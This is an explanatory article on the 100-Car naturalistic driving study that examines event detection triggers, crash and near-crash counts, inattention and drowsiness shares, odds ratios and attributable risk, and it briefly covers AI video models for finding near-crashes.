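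Overall accuracy can also be misleading when real events are rare. The team tried another statistical method, logistic regression, which correctly rejected 99.9 percent of invalid events but caught only 7.3 percent of valid ones. Because only 8.3 percent of clips were valid, it would still be right about 92 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the discriminant analysis.

### What triggers cannot find

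Most triggers detect a sudden movement or a rapidly closing gap. If a driver nods off on an empty road, drifts slowly across the line, wakes up a few seconds later and steers back gently, none of the triggers in the table would mark the drift. They would also miss a driver who reads a message for several seconds on a clear road, or runs a red light when nothing is coming. These drivers may have taken as much risk as one who had to brake, but were lucky that nothing was in the way.

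The team tried to detect drifting with a camera-based system that tracked lane markings. The system's lane triggers found just 0.6 percent of all valid events, and 96.1 percent of the clips they marked were invalid. Extra triggers using side radar, which only some of the cars had, did little better.

The list therefore consists mostly of situations where somebody reacted sharply or another vehicle was close. It is less useful for studying how often people drive half asleep, or whether drivers who never react differ from those who react just in time.

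Random sampling could show how many events the triggers miss. Reviewers would watch randomly chosen clips of driving that no trigger had marked, without knowing how the clips were chosen, and count the real events. The rarer the missed events are, the more clips reviewers would need to watch.

The study's 43,000 hours of driving contain about 1.7 million 90-second clips, and the triggers marked roughly 110,000 of them. If the triggers missed as many events as they found, there would be about one event for every 176 unmarked clips. A sample of 1,000 unmarked clips, which would take about 20 hours to review, should contain five or six events.

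The number of missed near-crashes is much harder to estimate. If the triggers had missed as many as they found, about one in 2,100 unmarked clips would contain a missed near-crash. Reviewers would have to watch roughly 6,300 clips and find none to rule out a miss rate that high with 95 percent confidence, which would take about 126 hours at 50 clips an hour. They would probably find missed events sooner if more of the sample came from driving that had almost activated a trigger, but the researchers would then have to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

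The 20,000 baseline epochs cover too little driving to be useful for finding near-crashes. At six seconds each, they total only about 33 hours, which would contain less than one near-crash on average at the rate found in the study.

### Finding near-crashes with newer AI models

In 2006, Dingus and colleagues concluded that people would have to check triggered events on video for the foreseeable future. Computer vision can now automate part of that work. Some systems search the video directly, while others also describe what happened.

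*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes systems that work in two stages. An image-recognition model first sorts dashcam footage into crashes, near-misses and ordinary driving. A multimodal model, which can process images and text, then analyses the clips of interest and describes the event. The 100-Car Study divided the work in a similar way, but in these systems software also does much of the human reviewer's job.

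One of these systems treats a clip as a crash if the first model gives it a probability above 0.5, and as a near-miss if the probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. This is a questionable way to define a near-miss, because the probability reflects the model's uncertainty about the clip, which may not match how close the vehicles came to colliding. A blurred clip of ordinary traffic might score 0.45, while a clear video of a car stopping just in time might score close to zero because no crash occurs.

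*Large Language Models for Crash Detection in Video* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) surveys methods published between 2023 and 2025, including some that need less detailed labelling. It also covers new roadside video datasets such as TU-DAT. A roadside camera can record conflicts between any passing vehicles but cannot follow one driver for a year.

Dashcam datasets have also become more detailed. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), a paper on warning drivers with vision-language models, describes earlier collections such as DAD and DADA-2000 as focused on whether and when a crash would occur. MM-AU adds written explanations of why accidents happened and how they could have been prevented. NEXAR-Collision includes near-collisions and marks when a system should warn the driver. The BADAS models learn from large dashcam collections to predict threats to the car carrying the camera.

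Predicting a crash is harder than finding one afterwards. In the 100-Car team's tests, its best gap-and-speed rule identified 10 of 11 crashes with a vehicle ahead when it used data up to the impact, six when the data ended one second before impact, and none when the data ended two seconds before. A system that searches old recordings can also use data from after the event, so its error rate may be very different from that of a warning system.

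Another approach does not need examples of crashes, which could help because few are recorded. *Observe Before You Alert* cites a model called GSSM, which learned from large amounts of naturalistic driving to identify unsafe departures from normal behaviour. But the model may flag unusual driving that is safe and miss dangerous habits that are common, so researchers would still need to check what it flags.

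Dashcam footage also usually shows only the road. The 100-Car reviewers could see the driver's face and hands, which helped them tell a planned manoeuvre from a last-second reaction. A model would need similar video to make the same judgment, and access to the face video in SHRP2 is tightly restricted.

The base-rate problem applies to these newer models too. NEXAR-Collision uses average precision, a score based on the share of flagged clips that are real at different thresholds, which depends on how common real events are in the test. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of crashes and near-crashes and wrongly flags 5 percent of other clips. In a test where half the clips are real events, about 95 percent of the flagged clips would be real. If the same model searched all 1.7 million stretches of the 100-Car recordings, it would find about 750 of the 830 known crashes and near-crashes, but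 would also wrongly flag about 86,000 other clips.

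## How many crashes, near-crashes and inattentive drivers the 100-Car Study found

The reviewers' final list contained 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. The team also knew of 82 crashes, 69 of them with complete data. Over almost 43,000 hours of driving, there was about one incident every five hours, one near-crash every 57 hours and one crash every 520 hours.

The team had expected up to 26 crashes, 520 near-crashes and more than 25,000 incidents. It found about three times as many crashes as expected and a third as many incidents.

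Rates per mile are less certain, because Dingus and colleagues give several totals for the distance driven. Their summary table lists 2,025,000 miles, 47,383 hours of data and an average speed of 29 miles per hour. These three figures cannot all describe the same driving:

47,383 hours × 29 miles per hour = 1.37 million miles

Elsewhere, the 100-Car Study report uses 1.37 million miles to calculate near-crash rates and 1.84 million to calculate crash rates. The larger figure equals the study's 4,554 vehicle-weeks multiplied by 404 miles a week, so it is probably an estimate of all the driving, whether or not the equipment was working. The smaller figure is probably the distance driven with usable recordings.

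The choice of mileage figure changes some rates by almost half. The study recorded a near-crash every 2,700 miles if the cars covered 2.025 million miles, but every 1,800 miles if they covered 1.37 million. The choice does not affect the ratios between types of event or the share of events that involved inattention.

### Most of the crashes were minor

The team sorted the 69 crashes with complete data into four levels of severity.

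| Level | What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| I | Police report, with an injury or an airbag deployment | 5 |
| II | Police report, with property damage only | 7 |
| III | No police report, with property damage only | 21 |
| IV | No police report, with a low-force contact or a tyre strike at more than 10 miles per hour | 36 |

More than half of the crashes were therefore at the lowest level, Level IV. Of the 24 crashes that involved only the driver's own car, 18 were at Level IV, and eight of the 24 happened while the driver was turning left or right, when it is easy to clip a kerb.

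A separate count of all 82 crashes puts 49 in a low-force group, in which the car hit or ran over something like a kerb, a median strip, a parking block or a small animal. The minimum speed at which hitting a kerb counted as a crash is not entirely clear. *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2009) describes the study's crashes as including kerb strikes at more than 35 miles per hour, rather than 10. Some of the 36 Level IV crashes might not qualify under the stricter rule.

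### What "over five times" means

The police knew of 15 of the 82 crashes. Dingus and colleagues conclude that, in urban and suburban areas, the total number of crashes may be "over five times higher" than the number reported to the police. Virginia Tech (2005) repeated this conclusion in a public fact sheet.

The arithmetic is right, since 82 divided by 15 is about 5.5. But the ratio compares everything the cameras and sensors could detect with the much smaller set of events that anyone would think of reporting, and few drivers would call the police after running over a kerb.

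The main report also gives two lower ratios of unreported to reported crashes, 2.9 in its text and 2.7 in the table beside it. The first is based on 41 crashes that were unreported or of unknown status and 14 that the police knew about, while 41 and 15 would give the second. Both look lower than "over five times" partly because they leave the reported crashes out of the first number. They also cover only about 55 crashes, apparently a narrower selection.

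The next table puts the different counts on the same footing.

| Crashes counted | Total | Known to police | Total ÷ known to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known crashes | 82 | 15 | 5.5 |
| The narrower selection | 55 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Rear-end collisions | 31 | 8 | 3.9 |
| Levels I to III, with complete data | 33 | 12 | 2.8 |

If a crash means an event that damages a car or injures a person, the last row is the most relevant, and the true number was nearly three times the police figure. The numbers are small, and all of these ratios may be somewhat too high because the team treated a crash as unreported if it did not know whether the police had been told.

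The rear-end collisions are still good evidence that police records miss many crashes, because a rear-end collision involves another vehicle and so can't be a kerb strike. Using local crash rates, the team had predicted about seven police-reported rear-end crashes and perhaps ten in total over 2.88 million miles. It found eight police-reported crashes and 31 in total over a much shorter distance.

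The definition of a crash also affects how common near-crashes seem. Dingus and colleagues write that near-crashes happened 15 times as often as crashes, but their final counts do not support this:

761 near-crashes ÷ 82 crashes = 9.3

761 near-crashes ÷ 69 crashes with complete data = 11.0

A ratio of 15 would require about 51 crashes, so it may come from an earlier or narrower count. Counting only the 33 crashes at Levels I to III would give a ratio of 23, and counting only the 15 that the police knew about would give 51. The ratio also differs greatly between types of crash, which matters when using near-crashes to predict crashes.

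### A few drivers had many of the events

The team had event counts for 107 of the 109 primary drivers. Eight of them, or 7.5 percent, had no events of any kind. Four drivers had more than 200 incidents each, and two had more than 50 near-crashes each.

| Crashes during the study | Drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |

These drivers had 65 crashes in total. The eight drivers with three or four crashes each, 7.5 percent of the group, had 28 of them, or 43 percent.

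If all 107 drivers had been equally likely to crash, two or three of them would probably still have had at least three crashes by chance. Eight drivers did, so the drivers almost certainly differed in how much risk they faced. They drove different distances, on different roads and in different ways.

Dingus and colleagues identified four drivers with unusually high rates per mile in all three categories of event. One, a woman aged 18 to 20, had 171 incidents and 19 near-crashes in 4,131 miles, or an incident every 24 miles. Together, the four drivers had 86 near-crashes, 11 percent of the study's total, and the team kept all four in the analysis.

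Klauer and colleagues later compared drivers with high and low rates of crashes and near-crashes. The high-rate group averaged 1,438 of these events per million miles, and the low-rate group 195. Grouping drivers by their event rates exaggerates the gap, because some were lucky or unlucky that year. But the high-rate drivers also braked and turned at more than 0.3 g significantly more often in baseline epochs, when nothing was going wrong. They were also younger, with an average age of 27, compared with 39 for the low-rate group.

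The rate of inattention-related crashes and near-crashes followed a similar pattern by age. Drivers aged 18 to 20 had up to four times as many per mile as some of the groups aged 35 and over.

### Inattention and the two categories that video added

Reviewers found inattention in 54 of the 69 crashes (78 percent) and in 497 of the 761 near-crashes (65 percent). They used four categories, and one event could fall into several of them:

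- **Secondary tasks**, such as eating, using a phone or talking to a passenger.
- **Drowsiness**, if it was moderate or severe.
- **Driving-related inattention to the forward roadway**, such as checking a mirror, a blind spot or the speedometer.
- **Non-specific glances**, in which the driver looked away from the road, but not at any object or person that the reviewer could identify.

Before the study, researchers mostly associated inattention with secondary tasks and drowsiness. The team added driving-related inattention after watching many events in which the driver was clearly concentrating on driving but looking in the wrong place at the wrong moment. Suppose the commuter from the earlier example is preparing to change lanes instead of reaching for a sandwich. She checks her blind spot over her shoulder, as drivers are taught to do, and the van ahead stops. A police officer probably wouldn't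 record this as inattention, and the commuter might not see it that way either.

Researchers found the non-specific glances by reviewing more closely where drivers were looking. Most of these glances were brief, so a driver would probably not remember them after a crash.

Secondary tasks were the most common category in both crashes and near-crashes, followed by driving-related inattention. Among events that involved inattention, non-specific glances played a part in nearly a tenth of crashes and nearly a fifth of near-crashes. Dingus and colleagues suggest that these glances may be less distracting than other kinds of inattention, which would give drivers a better chance of reacting in time.

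Some summaries of these findings are misleading. The main report's executive summary says that the driver was looking away from the road ahead in almost 80 percent of crashes, but that figure includes drivers who were drowsy or talking and may have been looking straight ahead. When the results came out in April 2006, Virginia Tech announced that nearly 80 percent of crashes involved inattention, and named distracting activities and drowsiness as the main causes. The announcement did not make clear that the figure also included drivers checking their mirrors.

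Only 29 percent of incidents involved inattention. Dingus and colleagues interpret the higher share among crashes as a sign that inattention makes events more severe. This is plausible because an alert driver can brake early and turn a possible crash into an incident. But part of the difference arises because the detailed glance review left out incidents. Without the non-specific glances, the share would be roughly 70 percent for crashes and a little over 50 percent for near-crashes, still well above 29 percent. The detailed review may also have turned up extra mirror checks, which would narrow the gap further.

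### Crashes into the vehicle ahead

The link with inattention was strongest when the driver had a conflict with a vehicle ahead. Inattention contributed to 14 of these 15 crashes, or 93 percent. Neale and colleagues report 13 of 14, also 93 percent, probably because they counted only rear-end collisions. In the remaining crash, the car left the road.

In all 14 rear-end collisions, the vehicle ahead had stopped. In 86 percent of them, the driver was more than two seconds behind it when the conflict began, which is usually enough time for someone who is watching to react. In the near-crashes, the vehicle ahead was most often still slowing down. Dingus and colleagues conclude that drivers generally cope well when the gap closes slowly or the traffic does what they expect.

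Phone use contributed to none of the crashes with a vehicle ahead, although it was the most common secondary task in near-crashes of this type, with 32 cases. Objects inside the car contributed to three of these crashes, more than any other secondary task. Across all crash types in the study, phone use contributed to about 9 percent of crashes, always during a conversation. In one of these, another vehicle hit the participant's car from behind. The reviewers counted the phone call as a contributing factor, but it is harder to see how a more attentive driver would have prevented that crash.

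### Drowsiness: 12 percent or 20 percent?

Drowsiness contributed to 12 percent of crashes and 10 percent of near-crashes. According to Dingus and colleagues, most estimates from crash databases were between 2 and 4 percent.

The main report also gives a figure of 20 percent, but only for single-vehicle crashes. Twelve percent of the 69 crashes is about eight, and 20 percent of the 24 single-vehicle crashes is about five. The two figures are therefore compatible, and most of the drowsy drivers who crashed did not hit another vehicle. That makes sense, since a driver who nods off can drift off the road.

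The 12 percent is imprecise because it is based on only about eight cases. Even if the crashes were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 6 to 21 percent. This is still above the database estimates, but the study's crashes were mostly minor and the databases contain mostly police-reported ones, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Most of the drowsiness-related crashes and near-crashes happened during the day, many of them on the morning commute. The team had recruited commuters, who do much of their driving in the morning, so this does not mean that mornings are more dangerous than nights.

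### Why these shares are not yet risks

Dingus and colleagues repeatedly warn that their inattention figures do not account for exposure, meaning how often and for how long drivers do the same things without trouble. For example, Virginia Tech's 2006 announcement reported that dialling a phone and talking on one were associated with almost the same number of crashes and near-crashes. But drivers spent much less time dialling, so dialling was more dangerous.

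Exposure is especially important for the new categories, because careful drivers often look away from the road too. If a driver glances at a mirror or the speedometer at random moments, on average once every ten seconds, about a quarter of all three-second stretches of driving will contain the start of a glance. Reviewers who looked at the three seconds before each crash would therefore find the start of a glance in about a quarter of cases, even if glances had no effect on safety.

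The reviewers were supposed to count a glance only if it contributed to the event, which should have removed some of these coincidences. But they knew that something had gone wrong, which made it easy to see a glance just before a crash as the cause. To find out how much inattention raises the risk, the team had to measure how common it was in baseline epochs and calculate odds ratios.

### Why the figure rose from 25 percent to 78 percent

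The team contrasted its 78 percent with earlier estimates of around 25 percent. Its figure is higher partly because the team could see more and partly because it counted more things as inattention.

Better observation clearly made a large difference. If the crashes that Wang and colleagues had to leave as unknown resembled the rest, their figure would rise from 25.6 to about 47 percent, even with no change in definition. Drowsiness was already a category in the older research, where it accounted for 2.6 percent of crashes, compared with 12 percent in the 100-Car Study. The 100-Car reviewers may have had a lower threshold for drowsiness, but they could also see a driver's eyelids droop.

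For the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, the reviewers recorded ten secondary tasks, so at most ten of these crashes, or 67 percent, involved one. Under the wider definition, which includes the other three categories of inattention, the share was 93 percent.

A rough calculation for all 69 crashes gives an idea of the size of this effect. Non-specific glances made up about 10 percent of the inattention-related crashes. Driving-related inattention was less common than secondary tasks but more common than drowsiness, so suppose that it made up 20 percent on its own. Without these two groups:

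54 crashes × 70 percent = about 38 crashes

38 ÷ 69 = 55 percent

On that assumption, the new categories explain about 23 points of the 52-point rise, or a little under half. Better observation probably explains much of the rest.

The split cannot be exact, because the older definition also included drivers who "looked but did not see", who accounted for 9.7 percent of crashes. On video, many of these drivers would be facing the road with their eyes open, so a reviewer would have no reason to call them inattentive.

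The two studies also examined crashes of different severity. Wang and colleagues used crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, while most of the 100-Car crashes caused little or no damage. Only 12 of the 69 crashes with complete data in the 100-Car Study had a police report, too few to show whether inattention is equally common in serious crashes.

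## From how common to how risky: comparing events with ordinary driving

The 100-Car reviewers found inattention in 78 percent of crashes and 65 percent of near-crashes, but also in 73 percent of a large sample of ordinary driving.

The 78 percent figure alone is therefore almost no evidence that inattention is dangerous. The broad category also mixes behaviours that may have opposite effects on risk. Drowsiness was much more common before crashes and near-crashes than in ordinary driving, but mirror checks and similar glances were less common, at 14 percent before these events and 27 percent in ordinary driving. Klauer and colleagues had to compare each behaviour separately to estimate its risk.

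### The baseline sample

The researchers drew the 20,000 baseline epochs at random from the year of recordings. Each epoch lasted six seconds, to match the window in which reviewers looked for secondary tasks around a crash or near-crash, from five seconds before the conflict began to one second after. The car had to be moving faster than 5 miles per hour, so a driver who used the phone only while stopped at red lights would appear attentive in this sample.

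Reviewers coded the driver's behaviour, the road, the traffic and the weather. They recorded exactly where the driver was looking for only 5,000 of the epochs, because the project could not afford more. In a test on 25 epochs, their coding agreed with an expert's 88 percent of the time.

They found secondary tasks in 54 percent of the epochs and drowsiness in 4 percent. An epoch counted if a task appeared at any moment in it, so the 54 percent overstates the share of time drivers spent on secondary tasks. Someone who adjusts the radio for three seconds once a minute spends 5 percent of the time on it, but a random six-second epoch has a 15 percent chance of catching part of it. Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, timed the tasks in a different sample from the same study and put their share of driving time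 at 23.5 percent.

### A worked odds ratio

For the risk estimates, Klauer and colleagues left out incidents. They also left out crashes and near-crashes that the reviewers blamed on someone other than the participating driver. That left 49 crashes and 439 near-crashes. They then counted four things:

- A: at-fault crashes and near-crashes in which the behaviour was present
- B: at-fault crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was attentive
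- C: baseline epochs in which the behaviour was present
- D: baseline epochs in which the driver was attentive

odds ratio = (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

Complex secondary tasks, such as dialling or reading, need several glances or button presses. Klauer and colleagues report the baseline counts for these tasks but not the event counts. Their odds ratio and confidence interval imply event counts of about 16 and 237.

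| | Complex task | Attentive |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault crashes and near-crashes | 16 | 237 |
| Baseline epochs | 49 | 2,224 |

(16 × 2,224) ÷ (237 × 49) = 3.06

The published figure is 3.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 5.5. The interval is wide mainly because it depends on only 16 events.

An odds ratio is almost equal to a ratio of risks when the outcome is rare. The team knew of fewer than 850 crashes and near-crashes in the study's 43,000 hours, which contain about 26 million six-second stretches. Readers can therefore reasonably treat an odds ratio of 3 as three times the risk, as long as nothing else differs between the two groups.

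The 2,224 epochs classed as "attentive" are about 45 percent of the sample with glance data, although only 27 percent of epochs were free of all four kinds of inattention. The figures probably differ because Klauer and colleagues stopped counting mirror checks as inattention after finding that these checks did not raise the risk.

### What the comparison found

Klauer and colleagues called a task simple if it needed at most one glance or button press, and moderate if it needed at most two. The table lists their main results and some individual tasks.

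| Behaviour | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, with no other inattention | 6.2 | 4.6 to 8.5 |
| Drowsiness, all cases | 4.2 | 3.3 to 5.5 |
| Complex secondary tasks | 3.1 | 1.7 to 5.5 |
| Moderate secondary tasks | 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Simple secondary tasks | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Reaching for a moving object | 8.8 | 2.5 to 31.2 |
| Reading | 3.4 | 1.7 to 6.5 |
| Applying make-up | 3.1 | 1.3 to 7.9 |
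| Dialling a hand-held phone | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.9 |
| Eating | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Reaching for an object that is not moving | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Talking or listening on a hand-held phone | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Talking to a passenger in the front seat | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.70 |
| Mirror and similar checks, over 2 seconds in total | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.83 |
| Mirror and similar checks, under 2 seconds in total | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.34 |

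The estimate of 1.4 for reaching for a stationary object covers the commuter reaching for her sandwich. Its interval includes 1, so the study doesn't show whether such reaching is dangerous. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether eating the sandwich while driving is dangerous.

The figure for moving objects is the highest, perhaps partly because some near-crashes set the objects moving, rather than the other way round. The reviewers' coding manual describes objects that start moving because of hard braking, acceleration or a sharp turn. Many near-crashes end in hard braking, and the six-second window includes the first second of the conflict, so in some cases a bag may have slid off the seat because the driver was already reacting to the conflict.

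The result for moderate tasks is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Klauer and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the risk separately for different conditions. If moderate tasks double the risk overall, they should raise it in most conditions, but the odds ratio was 0.80 in daylight, 0.86 in clear weather and 0.79 on straight, level roads, none significantly different from 1. Complex tasks did raise the risk in most conditions, though some of those estimates are also hard to reconcile, such as odds ratios of 5.1 in rain and 1.03 on wet roads.

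Klauer and colleagues explain the low odds ratios for mirror checks by saying that drivers who check their mirrors are generally alert. That is plausible, but the coding may also have lowered the ratios. Reviewers noted every mirror check they saw in ordinary driving, but in crashes and near-crashes they were supposed to count only glances that contributed to the event, so they may have left out checks that seemed harmless. This would lower the odds ratio for any behaviour that reviewers usually regard as innocent, including talking to a passenger.

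### Why dialling and talking have the same share

Population attributable risk combines how dangerous a behaviour is with how common it is. Klauer and colleagues calculated it as:

attributable risk = P × (OR − 1) ÷ [1 + P × (OR − 1)]

OR is the odds ratio, and P is the proportion of baseline driving in which the behaviour occurs. For complex tasks, P is 49 ÷ 2,273, or 0.0216. Multiplying P by 2.1 gives 0.045, and dividing that by 1.045 gives 4.3 percent.

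They report almost identical shares for dialling (3.58 percent) and for talking or listening on a hand-held phone (3.56 percent). Solving the formula for P shows how much more often drivers talked:

Dialling: 0.0358 ÷ (0.9642 × 1.79) = 0.021

Talking: 0.0356 ÷ (0.9644 × 0.29) = 0.127

Dialling added about six times as much risk, but talking was about six times as common.

The figures of 2 percent for dialling and almost 13 percent for talking overstate how much of their time drivers spent on each. In the worked example for complex tasks, the denominator of 2,273 epochs includes only the 49 with a complex task and the 2,224 with an attentive driver, leaving out those in which the driver was drowsy or doing something else. If attentive driving made up 45 percent of all epochs, dialling appeared in about 1 percent of them and talking in about 6.5 percent.

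The missing drivers also inflate the attributable risks. The published odds ratios and intervals imply about 14 at-fault events with dialling and 44 with talking. If the associations are causal, about nine of the 14 would not have happened without the dialling, and about ten of the 44 would not have happened without the talking. Each of these is about 2 percent of the 488 at-fault events, rather than 3.6 percent.

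The error is easier to see for drowsiness. Klauer and colleagues attribute 22 to 25 percent of crashes and near-crashes to it, but their tables list only 112 drowsiness-related events, or 13 percent of the 830 crashes and near-crashes. Even if the driver was at fault in all 112, they would make up only 23 percent of the at-fault events. A behaviour cannot cause more events than it was present in, so the 25 percent figure is impossible on either count.

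A common alternative formula avoids this by multiplying the share of events in which the behaviour occurred by (OR − 1) ÷ OR. With an odds ratio of 4.2, drowsiness would account for at most about 18 percent of at-fault events and roughly 10 percent of all crashes and near-crashes. That is still well above the 2 to 4 percent in most crash databases.

The published confidence intervals for these shares are also much too narrow. The interval for dialling is 3.3 to 3.9 percent, but the odds ratio used to calculate the share could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.9. Putting those limits into the same formula gives a range of about 1 to 7 percent. For talking, the range runs from slightly below zero, which would mean that talking prevented some events, to about 9 percent. The two published shares are therefore nearly equal partly by chance.

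### Two seconds away from the road

Many secondary tasks are probably dangerous because the driver has to look away from the road. Klauer and colleagues tested this by adding up how long the driver's eyes were off the road ahead during the six-second window, then comparing each range of totals with not looking away at all. They repeated the analysis excluding glances at mirrors or at traffic through the side windows.

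| Total time looking away | Odds ratio, all glances | Odds ratio, without mirror and window checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.9) |
| 0.5 to 1 second | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.1) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| 1 to 1.5 seconds | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.3) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.7) |
| 1.5 to 2 seconds | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) |
| More than 2 seconds | 2.2 (1.7 to 2.8) | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.9) |

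The two seconds are a total, so two glances of 1.1 seconds count as much as one of 2.2 seconds. American car makers have a guideline that a single glance at an in-car display should generally last no more than two seconds. Klauer and colleagues argue in their 2010 analysis that this is too lenient, because a driver can follow it and still spend most of a task looking away from the road.

A steady rise in risk fits these results at least as well as a threshold, and there is little reason to think the danger begins at exactly two seconds. The last row covers from just over two seconds to the full six, so the longest glances may account for much of the increase. The row above it already shows a hint of extra risk. When Klauer and colleagues later used 15-second windows, the odds ratio was 1.3 for drivers who looked away for a total of three seconds or more, and it rose as the total increased.

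The 2006 summary also warns that glances totalling over two seconds raise the risk "for any purpose", but the same study found an odds ratio of 0.45 for mirror and similar checks of that length. The warning is well supported for looking at a phone or a bag, but not for checking traffic.

On average, drivers who crashed had looked away for nearly two of the six seconds, and drivers in near-crashes for closer to one. In about 40 percent of crashes, near-crashes and incidents, the driver did not look away at all. Klauer and colleagues write that glances contributed to the other 60 percent, but drivers also look away during ordinary driving, so that conclusion requires a comparison with the baseline.

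### Risky drivers in the baseline

Klauer and colleagues sampled baseline epochs from each car in proportion to its total number of crashes, near-crashes and incidents, so a car with 5 percent of the events supplied 5 percent of the baseline. Four cars had no events and supplied no epochs. Two women, aged 18 and 41, had 966 events between them, so their cars supplied about a tenth of the epochs.

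Event rates differed enough between drivers for this to matter. In *How Risky Is It?*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Klauer, Sudweeks and colleagues (2006) compared the eighth of drivers with the highest event rates to the eighth with the lowest. The first group had 219.5 events per 10,000 miles and the second had 2.1. For each mile driven, the baseline therefore contains about 100 times as much driving from the first group as from the second.

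Klauer and colleagues defend the sample by pointing out that it includes 101 of the 109 primary drivers and that they chose it without using any information about behaviour. But a sample can include nearly every driver and still give some of them too much weight. If risky drivers eat, phone and reach for things more than others, the 54 percent is too high for the typical participant.

The effect on the odds ratios is different, and partly helpful. Suppose two people drive the same number of hours. The first uses a phone 40 percent of the time and has 90 events, and the second uses one 10 percent of the time and has 10 events. Suppose also that phone use doesn't affect the risk, and the first driver has more events only because he follows other cars too closely.

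The phone will be in use in 37 of the 100 events. If researchers sample the baseline by hours driven, they will find phone use in 25 percent of it and get an odds ratio of about 1.8 for a harmless behaviour. Sampling in proportion to events raises the baseline figure to 37 percent and gives the correct odds ratio of 1. The 100-Car sampling gave only partial protection against this error, because about nine-tenths of the events that determined the sample were incidents, which the risk estimates do not use.

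The sampling is a bigger problem for another result. Klauer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between how often drivers had inattention-related crashes and near-crashes and how often they were inattentive in the baseline. They conclude that the drivers who have these events are those who are habitually inattentive. But if they counted each driver's inattentive epochs, rather than the proportion of that driver's epochs that were inattentive, the sampling itself produced much of the correlation, because drivers with more events had more baseline epochs and so more chances to be seen eating or phoning.

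### Drivers choose their moments

A driver may wait for a quiet stretch of road before dialling. The study would then compare dialling in easy conditions with attentive driving in all conditions, and dialling would look safer than it is. Phone use could also look more dangerous than it is. A driver who is late for work might phone the office and also drive too fast, and the study would attribute some of the risk from speeding to the call.

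Klauer and colleagues found little sign that drivers waited for easier conditions before starting a distracting task. Complex and moderate tasks were about as common in the dark as in daylight, in rain as in clear weather, and in heavy traffic as in light. But these categories are too broad to show whether a driver in heavy traffic waited until the car ahead had pulled away.

When drivers choose to look away could matter a great deal. Klauer and colleagues tried to identify inattentive drivers from speed, throttle, braking and steering forces in the baseline epochs, but did barely better than chance. One of their explanations is that inattention makes little difference until something unexpected happens. If so, the risk depends on whether drivers look away when a surprise is likely, which broad categories of weather and traffic cannot capture.

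The estimates also combine crashes with near-crashes. Ninety percent of the at-fault events were near-crashes, so the odds ratios mostly describe the risk of having to brake or swerve violently. Guo (2010), in *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, argues that combining the two makes the estimates more precise but tends to understate the risk of a crash. How well this holds depends on how closely near-crashes resemble crashes.

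### Other ways to make the comparison

The original odds ratios did not adjust for anything else the driver was doing. In the AAA Foundation report, Klauer and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the association with each behaviour while holding the others in the model constant. The odds ratio for drowsiness fell to 2.9, so some of the risk first attributed to drowsiness probably came from other behaviours. Inappropriate speed also had an odds ratio of 2.9, and aggressive driving had one of 2.1.

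Researchers can also use a *case-cohort* design, in which they sample baseline driving in proportion to the time each car spent on the road, whether or not it had any events. This gives a better estimate of how common a behaviour is, but it brings back the problem in the example of the two drivers. Guo handles this with a statistical model that gives each driver a separate underlying level of risk. With this design, drowsiness raised the risk about sixfold and complex tasks about threefold, which is close to the original results.

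A *case-crossover* design compares each driver with the same driver at other times. Suppose the commuter has her near-crash at 5:40 on a Tuesday evening, just before a junction. The researchers try to find 15 earlier stretches of her driving, each on a weekday, within two hours of the same time, and either within 100 metres of the same spot or in a similar position relative to a junction. If she was reaching for something in the near-crash but in only one of the 15 comparisons, that is evidence that reaching is risky. Her age, skill and usual driving style cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in the near-crash and the comparisons.

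The table compares the main estimates from the different methods.

| Method | Drowsiness | Complex tasks | Moderate tasks | Eyes off the road for over 2 of 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 4.2 to 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Adjusted for other behaviours | 2.9 | – | – | 1.9 |
| Case-cohort | about 6 | about 3 | – | – |
| Case-crossover | 38.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The case-crossover estimates for tasks and glances are all lower than the original ones, which suggests that differences between drivers and situations had inflated the originals. Complex tasks are still clearly associated with higher risk, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.6. The evidence that moderate tasks are dangerous is now weak, because their interval starts at 1.0.

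The odds ratio for drowsiness rose instead, to 38.7. Klauer and colleagues describe the two methods as consistent in finding that drowsiness raises the risk, but one estimate is about nine times the other. Drowsiness is hard to recognise in a short clip of normal driving, and reviewers had much longer clips for crashes and near-crashes. If they missed many drowsy drivers in the comparison clips, the odds ratio would be far too high. The safest conclusion is that drowsy driving is considerably more dangerous than alert driving, but this study cannot establish by how much.

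Matching has limits too. Klauer and colleagues say they may have overlooked important factors, such as traffic density and the number of lanes. Even if they had matched those, they could not have matched the commuter's reason for reaching for her sandwich when she did.

### Can recordings show what causes crashes?

Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013), in *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world*, argue that naturalistic studies cannot, strictly speaking, show cause and effect, because the researchers control none of the variables. They describe a study in which talking on a mobile phone was associated with fewer critical incidents. Perhaps drivers called only when the risk was low, or knew the call was a distraction and made an extra effort to concentrate. The researchers who ran the study suggested that drivers on the phone look at the road ahead more, which helps them notice hazards.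 Carsten and colleagues say that recordings alone are not enough to choose between these explanations.

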